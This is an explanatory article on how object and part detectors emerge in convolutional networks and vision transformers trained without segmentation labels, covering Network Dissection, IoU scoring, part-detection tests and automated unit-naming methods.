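# Object and part detectors that emerge in image networks trained without segmentation labels

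## Image networks, their units, and what "no segmentation labels" means

An image network is a long calculation that turns the pixels of a photograph into an output, such as the name of a place. Some of the intermediate numbers, which are the outputs of the network's units, track particular objects even when nobody marked where objects were in the training pictures. *Object detectors emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) gives the standard example. It describes a network that learned to sort photographs into 205 kinds of place, such as bedrooms, streets and restaurants, from 2.4 million pictures labeled only with the kind of place. A layer near the network's output has 256 units, and six of them respond to lamps, each to a particular type.

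Earlier studies had found similar units. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network without labels on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. One neuron separated faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy (answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%). The network was also sensitive to cat faces and human bodies. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced strong responses inside an image classifier back to the pixels that caused them. They found that units in the fourth layer responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and units in the fifth responded to whole objects.

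### From pixels to activation maps

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers, and each layer slides a set of small filters, which are blocks of weights, over the output of the layer below. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the input resembles the pattern in the filter. The layer then replaces negative sums with zero. It often also keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. This step, called max pooling, shrinks the grid and makes the result less sensitive to exact position.

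In the classifier of Zeiler and Fergus, the first layer applies 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, to an image of 224 by 224 pixels. After pooling, the result is 96 grids of 55 by 55 values, one per filter. Each filter with its output is called a unit, or channel, and its grid is the unit's activation map for that image. The next layer's filters run over all 96 grids together, so they can respond to combinations of first-layer features. Units in layer 2 respond to corners and edge-and-colour patterns, and units in layer 3 respond to textures such as mesh. Because a unit uses the same weights at every position, one that responds to lamps can do so anywhere in the image, and the high values in its activation map will lie roughly over the lamp.

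Training, rather than a designer, determines what the filters respond to. It starts from random or near-random weights. For each labelled picture, the network computes a probability for every possible class, and a loss function measures the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and training shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss depends only on the class probabilities, so it has no term for what an intermediate unit responds to or where in the picture it responds.

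Later layers have coarser grids. In the scene network, the maps shrink from 55 by 55 values in the first layer to 13 by 13 in the fifth, and to 6 by 6 after the last pooling step, where the lamp units are. A late convolutional unit can therefore indicate the region of an object but cannot trace a fine outline. The layers after the last pooling step mix all positions together, so each of their units gives one number for the whole picture.

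The receptive field of a value in such a grid is the region of the picture that can affect it. Its theoretical size follows from the filter and pooling sizes. In the scene network it grows from 19 pixels across after the first pooling step to 195 after the last, which is most of the image. Zhou and colleagues measured the region that mattered in practice. They took the pictures that activated a unit most strongly, covered squares of 11 by 11 pixels at about 5,000 positions in each, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. The measured field averaged 72 pixels across after the last pooling step, a little over a third of the theoretical width, and 17.8 after the first, close to the theoretical 19. A late activation map is therefore a better guide to location than the theoretical size suggests.

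### Patches, attention and the CLS token

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the transformer from language processing, where it takes in a sequence of words or word fragments, called tokens. The resulting vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and treats each patch as a token. A 224-pixel image gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all. The network flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds a second learned vector that depends on the patch's position in the grid. It also puts a class token, or CLS, at the front of the sequence. CLS corresponds to no patch, but it collects information from the other tokens through the layers, and the final classifier uses only the CLS vector. A patch's feature is the vector that the network holds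 for that patch at any given layer.

Tokens exchange information through attention. Each token *i* produces three vectors from its current state: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight with which token *i* draws on token *j* depends on how well the query of one matches the key of the other:

A(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the division makes the weights of each token add up to 1. For token *i*, the attention step then outputs the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices. After attention, a small network processes each token separately, and its neurons are the transformer's closest equivalent to the channels of a convolutional layer. An attention map is made by arranging the weights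 from CLS to the 196 patches in the patches' 14 by 14 grid, and it shows where CLS draws its information from.

A convolutional layer has neighbourhoods built into it, because each filter covers only adjacent positions. Attention spans the whole image from the first layer, and the position vectors start out with no information about which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that neighbouring patches have similar position vectors after training. They also measured the average distance over which each head gathers information, which they compare to receptive field size. In the lowest layers, some heads already gather information from most of the image while others use only nearby patches, and the distance grows with depth. A patch feature in a late layer can therefore contain information from anywhere in the image, so whether it still describes its own patch needs to be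 tested.

### What the training signal contains

Segmentation means dividing the pixels of an image into groups. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era*, distinguish semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class such as "dog"; instance segmentation, which separates one dog from another; and panoptic segmentation, which does both. Systems for these tasks usually learn from masks, which mark the exact pixels of each object. Segment Anything, a system the survey covers, learned from 1 billion masks on 11 million images.

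A network trained "without segmentation labels" is trained without segmentation masks, boxes or scribbles marking objects. The phrase covers only training, and researchers still need masks afterwards to measure how well a unit or a map fits an object. Four kinds of training signal recur in this literature.

With object labels, each picture has one class name. The usual collection is ImageNet, whose standard version has about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes. The label names something in the picture but gives no coordinates. Scene labels, as in the 205-place collection, give even less information about objects, since "bedroom" names none of the things in the room. Zhou and colleagues also examined a network of the same architecture trained on ImageNet, and 15 of the 256 units in its last pooling layer responded to dogs. ImageNet has many animal classes, so these dog units are less surprising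 than a lamp unit in a scene classifier, which was trained without lamp labels.

CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text from the internet. It turns each image into one vector and each text into another, and training pushes the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. A caption may mention several objects and even say that one is to the left of another, but it does not tie any word to any pixel. CLIP's last attention step also pools over the whole image, which according to the survey encourages similar vectors at different positions, and this is why the standard model recognizes what is in a picture better than where it is. Some location information remains, however. A later method called MaskCLIP changed that last step so that each patch draws only on itself, and by the survey's figure this raised CLIP's segmentation score on one benchmark by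 11% without further training.

Self-supervised training derives its task from the pictures alone. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared networks trained on such tasks, including colouring grey pictures, solving jigsaw puzzles made from image tiles, putting video frames in order and predicting the sound that went with a frame. The most important such method for vision transformers is DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021). DINO takes several crops from one picture and passes them to two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. Training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for another, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. The comparison uses only the CLS token, which in DINO is not tied to any label.

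None of these signals gives the location of an object or part, but training still contains some spatial information. A jigsaw task is about the position of tiles, though not of objects. DINO takes its crops from different places in the same picture, so the network has to produce matching outputs for shifted views. Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, tested how much that shift matters. They trained DINO-style networks on ImageNet and then checked whether the feature of a patch on one object had its nearest match at the corresponding point on another object of the same category. With two large crops from each picture, 31.2% of the matches were correct. The figure fell to 20.1% when the views were colour-altered versions of a single crop, with no shift between them, and to 7.3% when the crops came from different pictures of the same class. Using class information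 in that last setup did not make up for taking the crops from different pictures. These runs used one modest training budget and one family of methods, and Sunagad and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for other kinds of self-supervision.

### Three different findings

People say that segmentation "emerges" in all of these networks, but the word covers three observations that need separate evidence.

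One claim is that the activation map of a single unit overlaps an object, as with the lamp units. This claim concerns the same channel across many pictures, so an experimenter can name the channel, switch it off and see what changes.

An attention map can also outline the foreground, as Caron and colleagues reported for the CLS token in the last layer of DINO. The map is a set of weights that the network computes anew for each picture. It can separate a bird from the sky without identifying it as a bird, and there may be no single unit that corresponds to the bird.

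The remaining observation is that when patch features are grouped by similarity, the groups coincide with parts. For example, patches on the heads of two different dogs fall in the same group. The grouping uses the whole feature vector, which has 1,024 numbers per patch in a "Large" transformer, and the part may not show up in any single number.

Because these are different things, the lamp units in the scene classifier don't contradict the results of Caron and colleagues, who write that information about segmentation emerges more clearly in self-supervised transformers than in transformers trained with labels or in convolutional networks. The scene classifier was a convolutional network trained with labels, but their direct comparison of masks was between attention maps in transformers, and the scene classifier has no CLS token or attention map to threshold. Caron and colleagues add that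 self-supervised convolutional networks do contain information about segmentation, but that extracting it takes dedicated methods.

A semantic part is a region of an object that people have a word for, such as a head, a leg or a wheel. In the scene-network study, Zhou and colleagues warned that the parts useful for recognition need not be the ones with names. For example, a network could recognize faces from regions quite different from the mouth, nose and eyes. The labels used for scoring also reflect annotators' choices. Bau and colleagues assembled a test collection with 234 part names and merged finer labels, so that "left front cat leg" counts as both "leg" and "cat". A unit that responds reliably to a region outside such a list still scores badly.

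A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property out of a network's activations while the network stays fixed. The most common kind, the linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer. Sunagad and colleagues trained a linear probe on the frozen CLS vector of their two-crop network, and it predicted the correct ImageNet class 72.6% of the time. Only the probe was trained with labels. A good score shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. It does not show that any one unit carries the information, since the sum covers the whole vector, or that the network uses it. A probe trained on masks uses segmentation labels, even if the network was trained without them.

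## Finding and scoring units that detect objects

To call a unit a lamp detector, someone has to see what activates it, choose a name, and check how often the name fits. Zhou and colleagues used human judges for this in 2014. In 2017, Bau and colleagues replaced the judges with a fixed collection of masks and a formula. Their method, Network Dissection, made it practical to score every unit of a large network and to compare networks.

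### Human labels for a scene network

The 2014 study compared two networks with the same architecture, AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three others. One had learned to classify the 205 kinds of place and the other ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, with test accuracies of 50.0% and 57.4%. Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 pictures, half of objects and half of scenes, through both networks and selected the 100 that activated each layer most. In the second pooling layer, object pictures made up similar shares of the top 100, 55% for the object network and 47% for the scene network. Near the output, the shares were 78% and 24%, so the training task mainly affects the later layers.

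Researchers tested which parts of a picture the scene network needed to classify it. They started with correctly classified pictures in which people had outlined every object. They repeatedly deleted the segment whose removal lowered the score of the correct class least, until the network gave a wrong answer. The remaining parts of bedroom pictures included the bed in 87% of cases but a window in only 21%. Bookstores kept a bookcase in 96% of cases, and art galleries kept paintings in 81%. The network evidently used objects to classify scenes, but the experiment did not show which units, if any, represented them.

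Zhou and colleagues used the occlusion measurements that gave the average receptive field of 72 pixels to find which part of a picture each unit responded to. They covered parts of each picture and mapped how the unit's activation changed, which showed the regions that mattered. They then centred these maps on the position where the unit was most active and averaged them over the pictures that activated it most strongly. They used the resulting field to cut out the regions that produced the unit's strongest responses.

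Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, then looked at the 60 cut-outs that activated each unit most strongly. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the cut-outs that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to object parts, objects and scenes. To catch careless work, each task included three images with strongly negative scores, and workers could submit only after marking these as misfits.

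A unit's precision is the share of its cut-outs that fit the theme. Precision was 84% for one of the lamp units, 96% for a unit labelled "legs", 70% for "pool table" and 54% for "shrubs". About 60% of the units in each layer were above 75%, and the comparison of levels included only these. Precision does not measure how a unit responds to pictures outside its top 60, so a lamp unit with 84% precision could still miss most lamps.

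The number of object detectors is uncertain. Lecture slides on the study by Zhou and colleagues give 151 of the 256 units in the last pooling layer for the scene network, and 59 of 256 for the object network. The paper gives neither figure, but it states that 115 of the scene network's units did not detect objects, which leaves 141. Both totals for the scene network probably include units below the 75% bar, because the 60% of units that met it, about 154, must also include detectors of colours, textures, parts and scenes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, later asked raters whether the human descriptions were valid for the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet. The raters accepted 194 of 256 units, of which 114 were object units. Depending on the count, between 45% and 59% of the layer detects objects.

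Several units often respond to the same kind of object. In the 2014 network, for example, units 49, 100 and 138 all responded to people. The number of units per object correlated only moderately, at 0.54, with how often the object appears in SUN, a database of scenes with outlined objects. Zhou and colleagues also identified the most useful object for recognizing each scene category, and counted how many categories each object was best for. This count correlated more strongly with the number of units, at 0.84, which fits the idea that training produces units for the objects that distinguish one scene category from another.

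### Scoring units against masks

Network Dissection tests each unit as if it were a segmentation system, using masks from Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which Bau and colleagues merged from five existing collections. In a talk on the method, they give its size as 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. The concepts include 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words occur under more than one type. Each concept has at least 10 images, and the average object has 491. Most labels mark exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

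The method leaves the network's weights unchanged. It runs every Broden image through the network and collects each unit's activations from all positions in all images. The unit's threshold *T* is the value that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. AlexNet's fifth layer has 169 positions per image, so a unit exceeds its threshold at fewer than one position per image on average. Each unit gets its own threshold because activations can be much larger in one unit than in another.

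The activation map is coarser than the human mask, so the method enlarges it to the same size. It does this by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring positions with weighted averages. All pixels at or above *T* form the unit's mask *M*. If *L* is the human mask for a concept, the unit's score for that concept is

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The bars denote pixel counts, and both sums run over the images *x*. The numerator counts pixels that are in both masks, and the denominator counts pixels that are in at least one. The formula adds up the pixels across images before dividing, so responses in images without the object also lower the score by enlarging only the denominator. The sums skip images that have no labels of the relevant type, since a texture photograph without object masks, for example, cannot show whether a unit detects lamps.

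A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the unit is named after the highest-scoring one. Bau and colleagues report that a different threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

The 0.5% threshold also affects the names units get. In the 2017 extension, Zhou and colleagues found that more units got general labels, such as colours and textures, when the threshold was looser. One unit responded most strongly to paintings and another to horses, but with a loose threshold the best match for both was the colour brown. A name from Network Dissection therefore describes a unit's strongest responses, and its weaker responses may be to something else.

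### What a passing score means

Suppose a unit is active on 20 cells of a grid, an object covers 100 cells, and 12 cells are in both. The union is 20 + 100 − 12 = 108 cells, so the IoU is 12/108, or 0.11. The unit passes easily, although it misses 88% of the object and 8 of its 20 active cells lie outside it. If only 5 of its active cells were on the object, the IoU would be 5/115, or 0.043, and the unit would still pass with three quarters of its active cells outside the object. A unit active on just 4 cells, all on the object, fails because its IoU is exactly 0.04 and the score must exceed 0.04.

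The example is fairly typical. The talk by Bau and colleagues shows units with scores of 0.13 for cars, 0.15 for roads and 0.12 for lamps. Scores go higher in deeper networks, and one train unit in ResNet-152 reaches 0.29. Even an IoU of 0.12 is well above chance. If the grid in the example had 1,000 cells and the 20 active ones were scattered at random, about 2 would land on the object and the score would be 0.02.

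The scores are low partly because the threshold keeps only the 0.5% of pixels where a unit is most active. If an object takes up 5% of the pixels, the highest IoU a unit can reach is 0.10, even if all the pixels it keeps fall on the object. For an object that fills more than 12.5% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU is below 0.04. A unit's IoU therefore depends partly on how large and how common the object is.

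When people write that a unit "segments" lamps, they mean that its strongest responses fall on lamps much more often than chance would predict, not that it traces a lamp's outline or covers the whole lamp. Zhou and colleagues scored the 2014 network's detectors on the SUN database by IoU and by average precision, which measures how well the strength of a response separates the object from everything else. Some detectors were much better at locating an object than at matching its outline. Beds had an average precision of 81.1% and an IoU of 24.6%. Billiard tables had an average precision of 42.6% but an IoU of only 3.2%, which is below the later cut-off.

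The IoU does not measure whether the classifier uses the unit; testing that requires experiments that switch units off. The IoU also matches human judgement only roughly. For the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of the human-written ones.

### How the counts vary between networks

With the 0.04 cut-off, Bau and colleagues found that 81 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene detect objects, 40 distinct kinds in all. That count of 81 is well below the 141 or 151 of 2014, but the network was trained on a different set of scenes and the test for detectors was different. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba give corresponding figures for ImageNet and for ResNet-152, a much deeper network whose last convolutional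 layer has 2,048 units.

| Network | Trained on | Object units | Distinct objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Scenes | 81 of 256 | 40 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 of 256 | 21 |
| ResNet-152 | Scenes | 774 of 2,048 | 84 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 858 of 2,048 | 75 |

In AlexNet, training on scenes produces more object units than training on ImageNet, and those units detect more distinct objects. In ResNet, the scene-trained version also detects more distinct objects, but the ImageNet version has more object units in total, so the usual summary that training on scenes produces more object detectors is only partly true. Dogs are the most frequent object among the detectors in the ImageNet networks, so many of these units duplicate each other.

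Object detectors appear mostly in late layers. When people labelled the units of the scene-trained AlexNet, they found 2 object units in the first layer, 22 in the second, and 109, 127 and 114 in the next three. The number of colour units fell from 36 in the first layer to 12 in the fifth. Network Dissection shows the same shift from colours and textures to objects and parts.

Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first among architectures by number of distinct concepts of all types, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They read this as a sign that deeper networks have more interpretable units. But they acknowledge that the measure favours large networks, and VGG came first when they divided the number of concepts by the number of units in the layer. When they tripled AlexNet's fifth layer to 768 units and simplified the layers after it, many more concepts appeared while accuracy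 hardly changed. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few.

Training without labels produced far fewer object detectors in these experiments. AlexNets trained to colour grey pictures, solve jigsaws or track objects in video had many texture units but few object units, and Bau and colleagues write that no self-supervised task came near training on ImageNet or scenes. The few object detectors they found often suited the task. For example, a network that predicted the sound accompanying a video frame had a unit for cars, which make a recognizable noise, with an IoU of 0.063. The colouring network, which received only grey input, had almost no colour units. Slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, show a tree unit from a colouring network at 0.039 and a head unit at 0.038, both just under the cut-off, so counting detectors misses some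 units that are only slightly weaker. All these methods date from 2017 or earlier, so the result does not cover later self-supervised training such as DINO. By contrast, a network that learned to write captions for pictures had many object detectors.

Bau and colleagues also retrained the scene AlexNet with one setting changed at a time. New random starting weights had little effect on the number of detectors. Dropout, which sets a random share of units to zero at each training step, normally acts on the layers after the convolutions. Without it, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 49.2%. Batch normalization rescales each unit's activations to a common average and spread within each batch of training pictures. Adding it raised accuracy to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors.

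Bau and colleagues suggest that the rescaling in batch normalization makes it easier for training to mix the units of a layer. That may be true for AlexNet, but batch normalization can't be the deciding factor in general, because the standard ResNet and DenseNet designs include it and have the most detectors.

Object detectors first appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. A unit can start detecting something else when the network is trained further on a new task. Zhou and colleagues further trained an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes. Of the 256 units in the fifth layer, 139 kept detecting the same concept. One unit switched from white dogs to waterfalls, and others switched from dogs to horses and cows. Most of the 117 units that changed still responded to a similar shape, texture or colour, so the new detectors seem to reuse much of what the old ones had learned.

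### Testing whether concepts line up with units

All of this assumes that single units are the right thing to examine. Szegedy and colleagues disputed this in 2013 because random combinations of units seemed just as meaningful as single units. If they were right, a mixture of lamp, bed and window units would also respond to something with a name, just as a lamp unit does.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer's activations. At each position, the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer give a list of 256 numbers, *f*, which defines a point in a space with one axis per unit. They multiplied *f* by a random orthogonal matrix *Q*, which turns the space without stretching it. Each number in the new list, *r* = *Qf*, is a weighted sum of all 256 old activations. The new list contains the same information, because multiplying it by the transposed matrix *Qᵀ* restores *f*. A network that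 undoes the rotation in this way before its next layer gives the same answers as before.

The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original, whereas it should have matched about as many if random combinations of units were as meaningful as individual units. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the amount of rotation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on a scene network and on an ImageNet network, and the number of concepts dropped in both.

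They also checked that the later layers could learn from rotated input by resetting the layers after the last pooling step and retraining them, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones, so the classifier does about equally well whether or not its input units have recognizable meanings.

The experiment is good evidence that training aligns nameable concepts with individual units more than chance would, but it compares units only with random combinations of them. A search for the best combination for lamps might find one that detects them better than any individual unit. Network Dissection evaluates one unit at a time, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation because a group of units may represent a concept together.

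### Naming units without a fixed list

Network Dissection can only give a unit a name that is in Broden, which lacks some concepts, such as the corner of a room, an example from Zhou and colleagues. A unit for the legs of wooden stools would also score poorly, because it covers only a small part of each chair. When a concept is missing, the unit often gets the nearest available name. People described one unit as "windows" and another as "horizontal lines", but Network Dissection labelled them "chequered" and "crosswalk". A GoogLeNet unit labelled "airplane" also responds to white ellipsoids.

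One remedy keeps the IoU test but generates the masks automatically. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025), the user writes a list of concepts and a segmentation model marks each one in the images. A unit's name can be a logical combination of up to three concepts, such as "white cats or dogs". The method also divides a unit's activations into five ranges and names each separately, so weaker responses get a name too. For 512 units of a scene-trained ResNet, the average IoU in the highest range was 0.079 with generated masks and 0.070 with human ones. In the lowest range, the averages were 0.212 and 0.219, respectively. Generated masks do about as well as human ones and take much less work to produce. But errors by the segmentation model now affect the scores, and the user still has to think of the right concept.

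Other methods use a model to propose the names. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier examples, including MILAN, which learned from human descriptions to write captions for units, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match a unit's top pictures with a large vocabulary. *LINE* itself starts with the names of ImageNet classes that activate the unit strongly, plus a few random ones. A language model takes these names and their scores and suggests a new concept, and an image generator draws five pictures of it. The unit's average activation on those pictures is the concept's score, which goes back to the language model for the next round. After ten rounds, the language model also suggests a more general concept that summarizes the top three. For one unit, the search began with "pool table" and found that "weightlifting" activated it more.

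Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the units' names on a benchmark that measures how often pictures of the named concept activate the unit more than control pictures do. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a scene-trained ResNet-50, LINE scored 0.94 and CLIP-Dissect 0.89. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the scores were 0.94 and 0.74. They also report that, on average, 25% of the concepts were missing from the predefined vocabularies.

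However, LINE has an advantage on this benchmark because both the benchmark and LINE's search use generated pictures. A second measure is the correlation between a unit's activation and how well each picture matches the name. On this measure, an older method, Describe-and-Dissect, did better than LINE on both scene-trained networks. All the average correlations were below 0.1, so even the best names account for little of how a unit's activation varies from picture to picture.

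LINE also does not test where a unit responds, because it reduces a convolutional unit's activation map to one number per picture. A unit named "weightlifting" might respond to the person, the barbell or the gym floor, and the score would not distinguish between them. Only a method that compares activation maps with masks, like that of La Rosa and Gilpin, can support the claim that a unit marks where an object is.

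*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also averages over positions for its ResNet units. It tests whether vision-language models, which take both images and text, name units better when given contrasting examples. It covers sparse-autoencoder features as well as ordinary channels, and includes a medical case using images of skin lesions.

In MAIA and its open version OpenMAIA, a model can experiment on a unit by selecting, generating or editing pictures and checking how the unit's activation changes. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses instructions from OpenMAIA, under which the model has up to 25 rounds before it must give a final name and should join concepts with "OR" if the unit responds to more than one. In a run on a local model, the pictures that activated the unit most were too large for the model's input at the naming stage, so the model used a written summary of the top four. Anything missing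 from the summary could enter the name only through later experiments.

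## Units for heads, legs and wheels, and how they combine

A unit can pass Network Dissection's IoU threshold for "head" while missing most heads. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) set a harder test in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measuring how many kinds of part a network's units can find reliably and counting both misses and false alarms. Zeiler and Fergus had reported units for dog faces and birds' legs based on strong responses in a few pictures, which didn't show how common or accurate such units are.

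### How a unit becomes a part detector

The test uses PASCAL-Part, which adds pixel-level part masks to the photographs of PASCAL VOC 2010, a standard benchmark for finding objects. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues merged overly fine labels, so that a car's front-left and back-left wheels both became "car wheel". They dropped parts that averaged 15 pixels or less in size and parts with ten or fewer examples. This left 105 parts of 16 object classes, counting a horse's head and a cow's head as different parts. A box was fitted around each mask.

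The network is AlexNet, trained first on ImageNet's class labels and then to detect objects in PASCAL VOC. The second stage used boxes around whole objects but no part labels, so this network had more information about location than a plain classifier. A version trained only on ImageNet did nearly as well.

Every local maximum in a unit's activation map, however weak, counts as a detection, and the activation there is its score. The detection starts as a box the size of the receptive field. In the fifth layer that box is square and covers most of the object, so it fits an ear or a leg badly. A regression therefore moves and resizes it. For each pairing of a unit with a part, the regression is trained on the true part boxes to predict the part's position, width and height from the position of the maximum and the activations in the 3 by 3 neighbourhood around it. If a unit always responds a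 little above the part, the regression can learn the offset, so the unit's detections can still count as correct.

A detection is correct if its box has an IoU of at least 0.4 with a true part box. The overall measure is average precision (AP), given here from 0 to 100. A unit must find many parts with few false alarms to get a high AP.

One unit may respond only to wheels seen from the side and another only to wheels seen at an angle, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also pooled the detections of several units. Because the fifth layer's 256 units have too many subsets to test them all, the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It started with 200 random subsets of about five units each, then recombined and altered the best ones over 100 rounds.

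The test conditions were generous because the network was given only crops around objects of the right class, so it could not produce false detections elsewhere in the scene. The same images had also been used to train the network, fit the regressions and search for combinations.

### Which parts pass

In this study, a part "emerges" if the best combination of fifth-layer units detects it with an AP above 30. Only 34 of the 105 parts meet this threshold. The table gives the AP for some of these 34 and some of the others.

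| Part | Best single unit | Gain from combining | Units combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse torso | 65.2 | +7.1 | 29 |
| Person head | 58.2 | +0.0 | 1 |
| Bicycle wheel | 57.1 | +6.1 | 16 |
| Cat head | 53.9 | +5.2 | 10 |
| Cow head | 24.6 | +17.1 | 34 |
| Horse leg | 23.4 | +9.6 | 14 |
| Cat ear | 17.5 | +2.8 | 10 |
| Horse head | 16.1 | +11.6 | 22 |
| Cat tail | 2.2 | +3.9 | 24 |
| Person foot | 1.6 | +1.0 | 6 |
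| Mean of all 105 | 19.0 | +5.2 | 18.8 |

A single unit detects human heads as well as any combination of units does. Cow-head detection needs 34 units to pass, and horse-head detection narrowly fails with 22, so the claim that the network has head units holds better for some animals than for others. Some units work across classes. For example, the same wheel units detect wheels on cars and bicycles.

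Without the regression, the mean AP of the best single units falls from 19.0 to 6.1, and only large parts such as torsos remain detectable. The choice of units also matters. Pooling all 256 units gives a mean of 9.2, because irrelevant units add false alarms. Pooling the individually best units gives 18.8, no better than using one, because these units tend to respond to the same views of a part. The genetic algorithm does better by finding units that complement each other.

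At least 37 of the 71 parts that fail the AP test still have units that respond to most of their instances, but these units also respond to too many other things. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also counted the parts for which a combination finds more than half the instances, regardless of false alarms. By coincidence this number is also 71. At most 34 of those parts can have passed the AP test, which leaves at least 37 that failed it.

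Detection is worst for small parts. Across the 105 parts, AP has a correlation of 0.7 with the part's average size relative to the object. Neighbouring positions in the activation map of AlexNet's fifth layer are about 17 pixels apart in the input, so an eye may fall within a single cell. Some failures may therefore be due more to the coarse map than to a failure to learn the part during training.

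Human judgement was a more lenient standard than the AP test. Two annotators looked at each of the 256 units separately for each object class. They saw the ten objects of that class that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and accepted a theme if it fitted at least seven. By this standard, 59 of the parts labelled in PASCAL-Part emerge, compared with 34 under the AP test. Another 29 parts that PASCAL-Part does not label also emerge, such as a bicycle's spokes and a dog's forehead. The annotators found more of the labelled parts largely because they saw only the strongest responses, where units look most specific.

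On average, 7% of the units responded to a semantic part of a given class, 3% to background such as grass, and 10% to other things, such as colours, fragments of parts and groups of parts. The annotators found no consistent theme for 78%. These figures can't be compared with the 45% to 59% of units that detected objects in the scene network, because here a wheel unit counts as a failure when the class is "cat".

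### Which parts matter for recognizing an object

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured how much each unit matters for a class by setting the units' activation maps to zero one at a time and recording how much the class score fell. On average, only 9 of the 256 units had a clear effect on any one class. The average score with all units was 69.2. Removing the nine influential units together lowered it by 48.6, and removing all the others lowered it by 28.8.

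About 40% of the influential units responded to a semantic part (a part with a name), compared with 7% of all units. Another 30% responded to other recognizable things, mostly fragments or groups of parts, and 18% had no theme the annotators could identify.

In a second test, the researchers blacked out a part's pixels instead of removing units from the network, and measured how much the score for the object's class fell. Wheels were the only part that mattered much for bicycles. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and windows for buses. Torsos mattered for horses and cows but less for cats and dogs. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest this is because pet photographs are often close-ups of the face, and because dogs' torsos vary more between breeds than horses' do.

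They conclude that parts useful for recognition emerge much more than other parts, because the fall in class score when a part is blacked out correlates with AP at 0.65. But the fall also correlates with the part's size at 0.87, and blacking out a torso removes far more of the picture than blacking out an ear. Size itself correlates with AP at 0.7. Together, these figures give a partial correlation of only about 0.1 between usefulness and AP when controlling for size, so the blackout test adds little evidence that usefulness matters apart from size. Wheels and human heads are better evidence, since they take up only about 20% of the object but reach an AP of around 60.

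The training task also matters. The mean AP for combinations in the fifth layer was 24.2 for the detection network, 23.2 for the AlexNet trained only on ImageNet labels, and 18.1 for one trained on scenes. This is consistent with the view that networks learn parts to the extent that parts help with the training task, but the scene network may also have scored lower because the test crops look less like its training pictures. Greater depth alone did not help. VGG16, a 16-layer network, reached 26.1 after detection training but only 22.1 with ImageNet labels alone, slightly less than AlexNet.

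### Concepts spread over several units

Pooling detections is a crude way to combine units, because every selected unit counts equally and none can count against a part. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, learned a weight for each unit instead. At each position of an image *x*, their predicted mask for a concept is

M(x; w) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

Here *Aₖ* is the activation of unit *k*, and *Tₖ* is its threshold, set as in Network Dissection. The bracket is 1 where the unit exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The sum therefore adds the weights, some of which may be negative, of the active units, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Positions where this value exceeds ½ form the mask. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the single-unit method.

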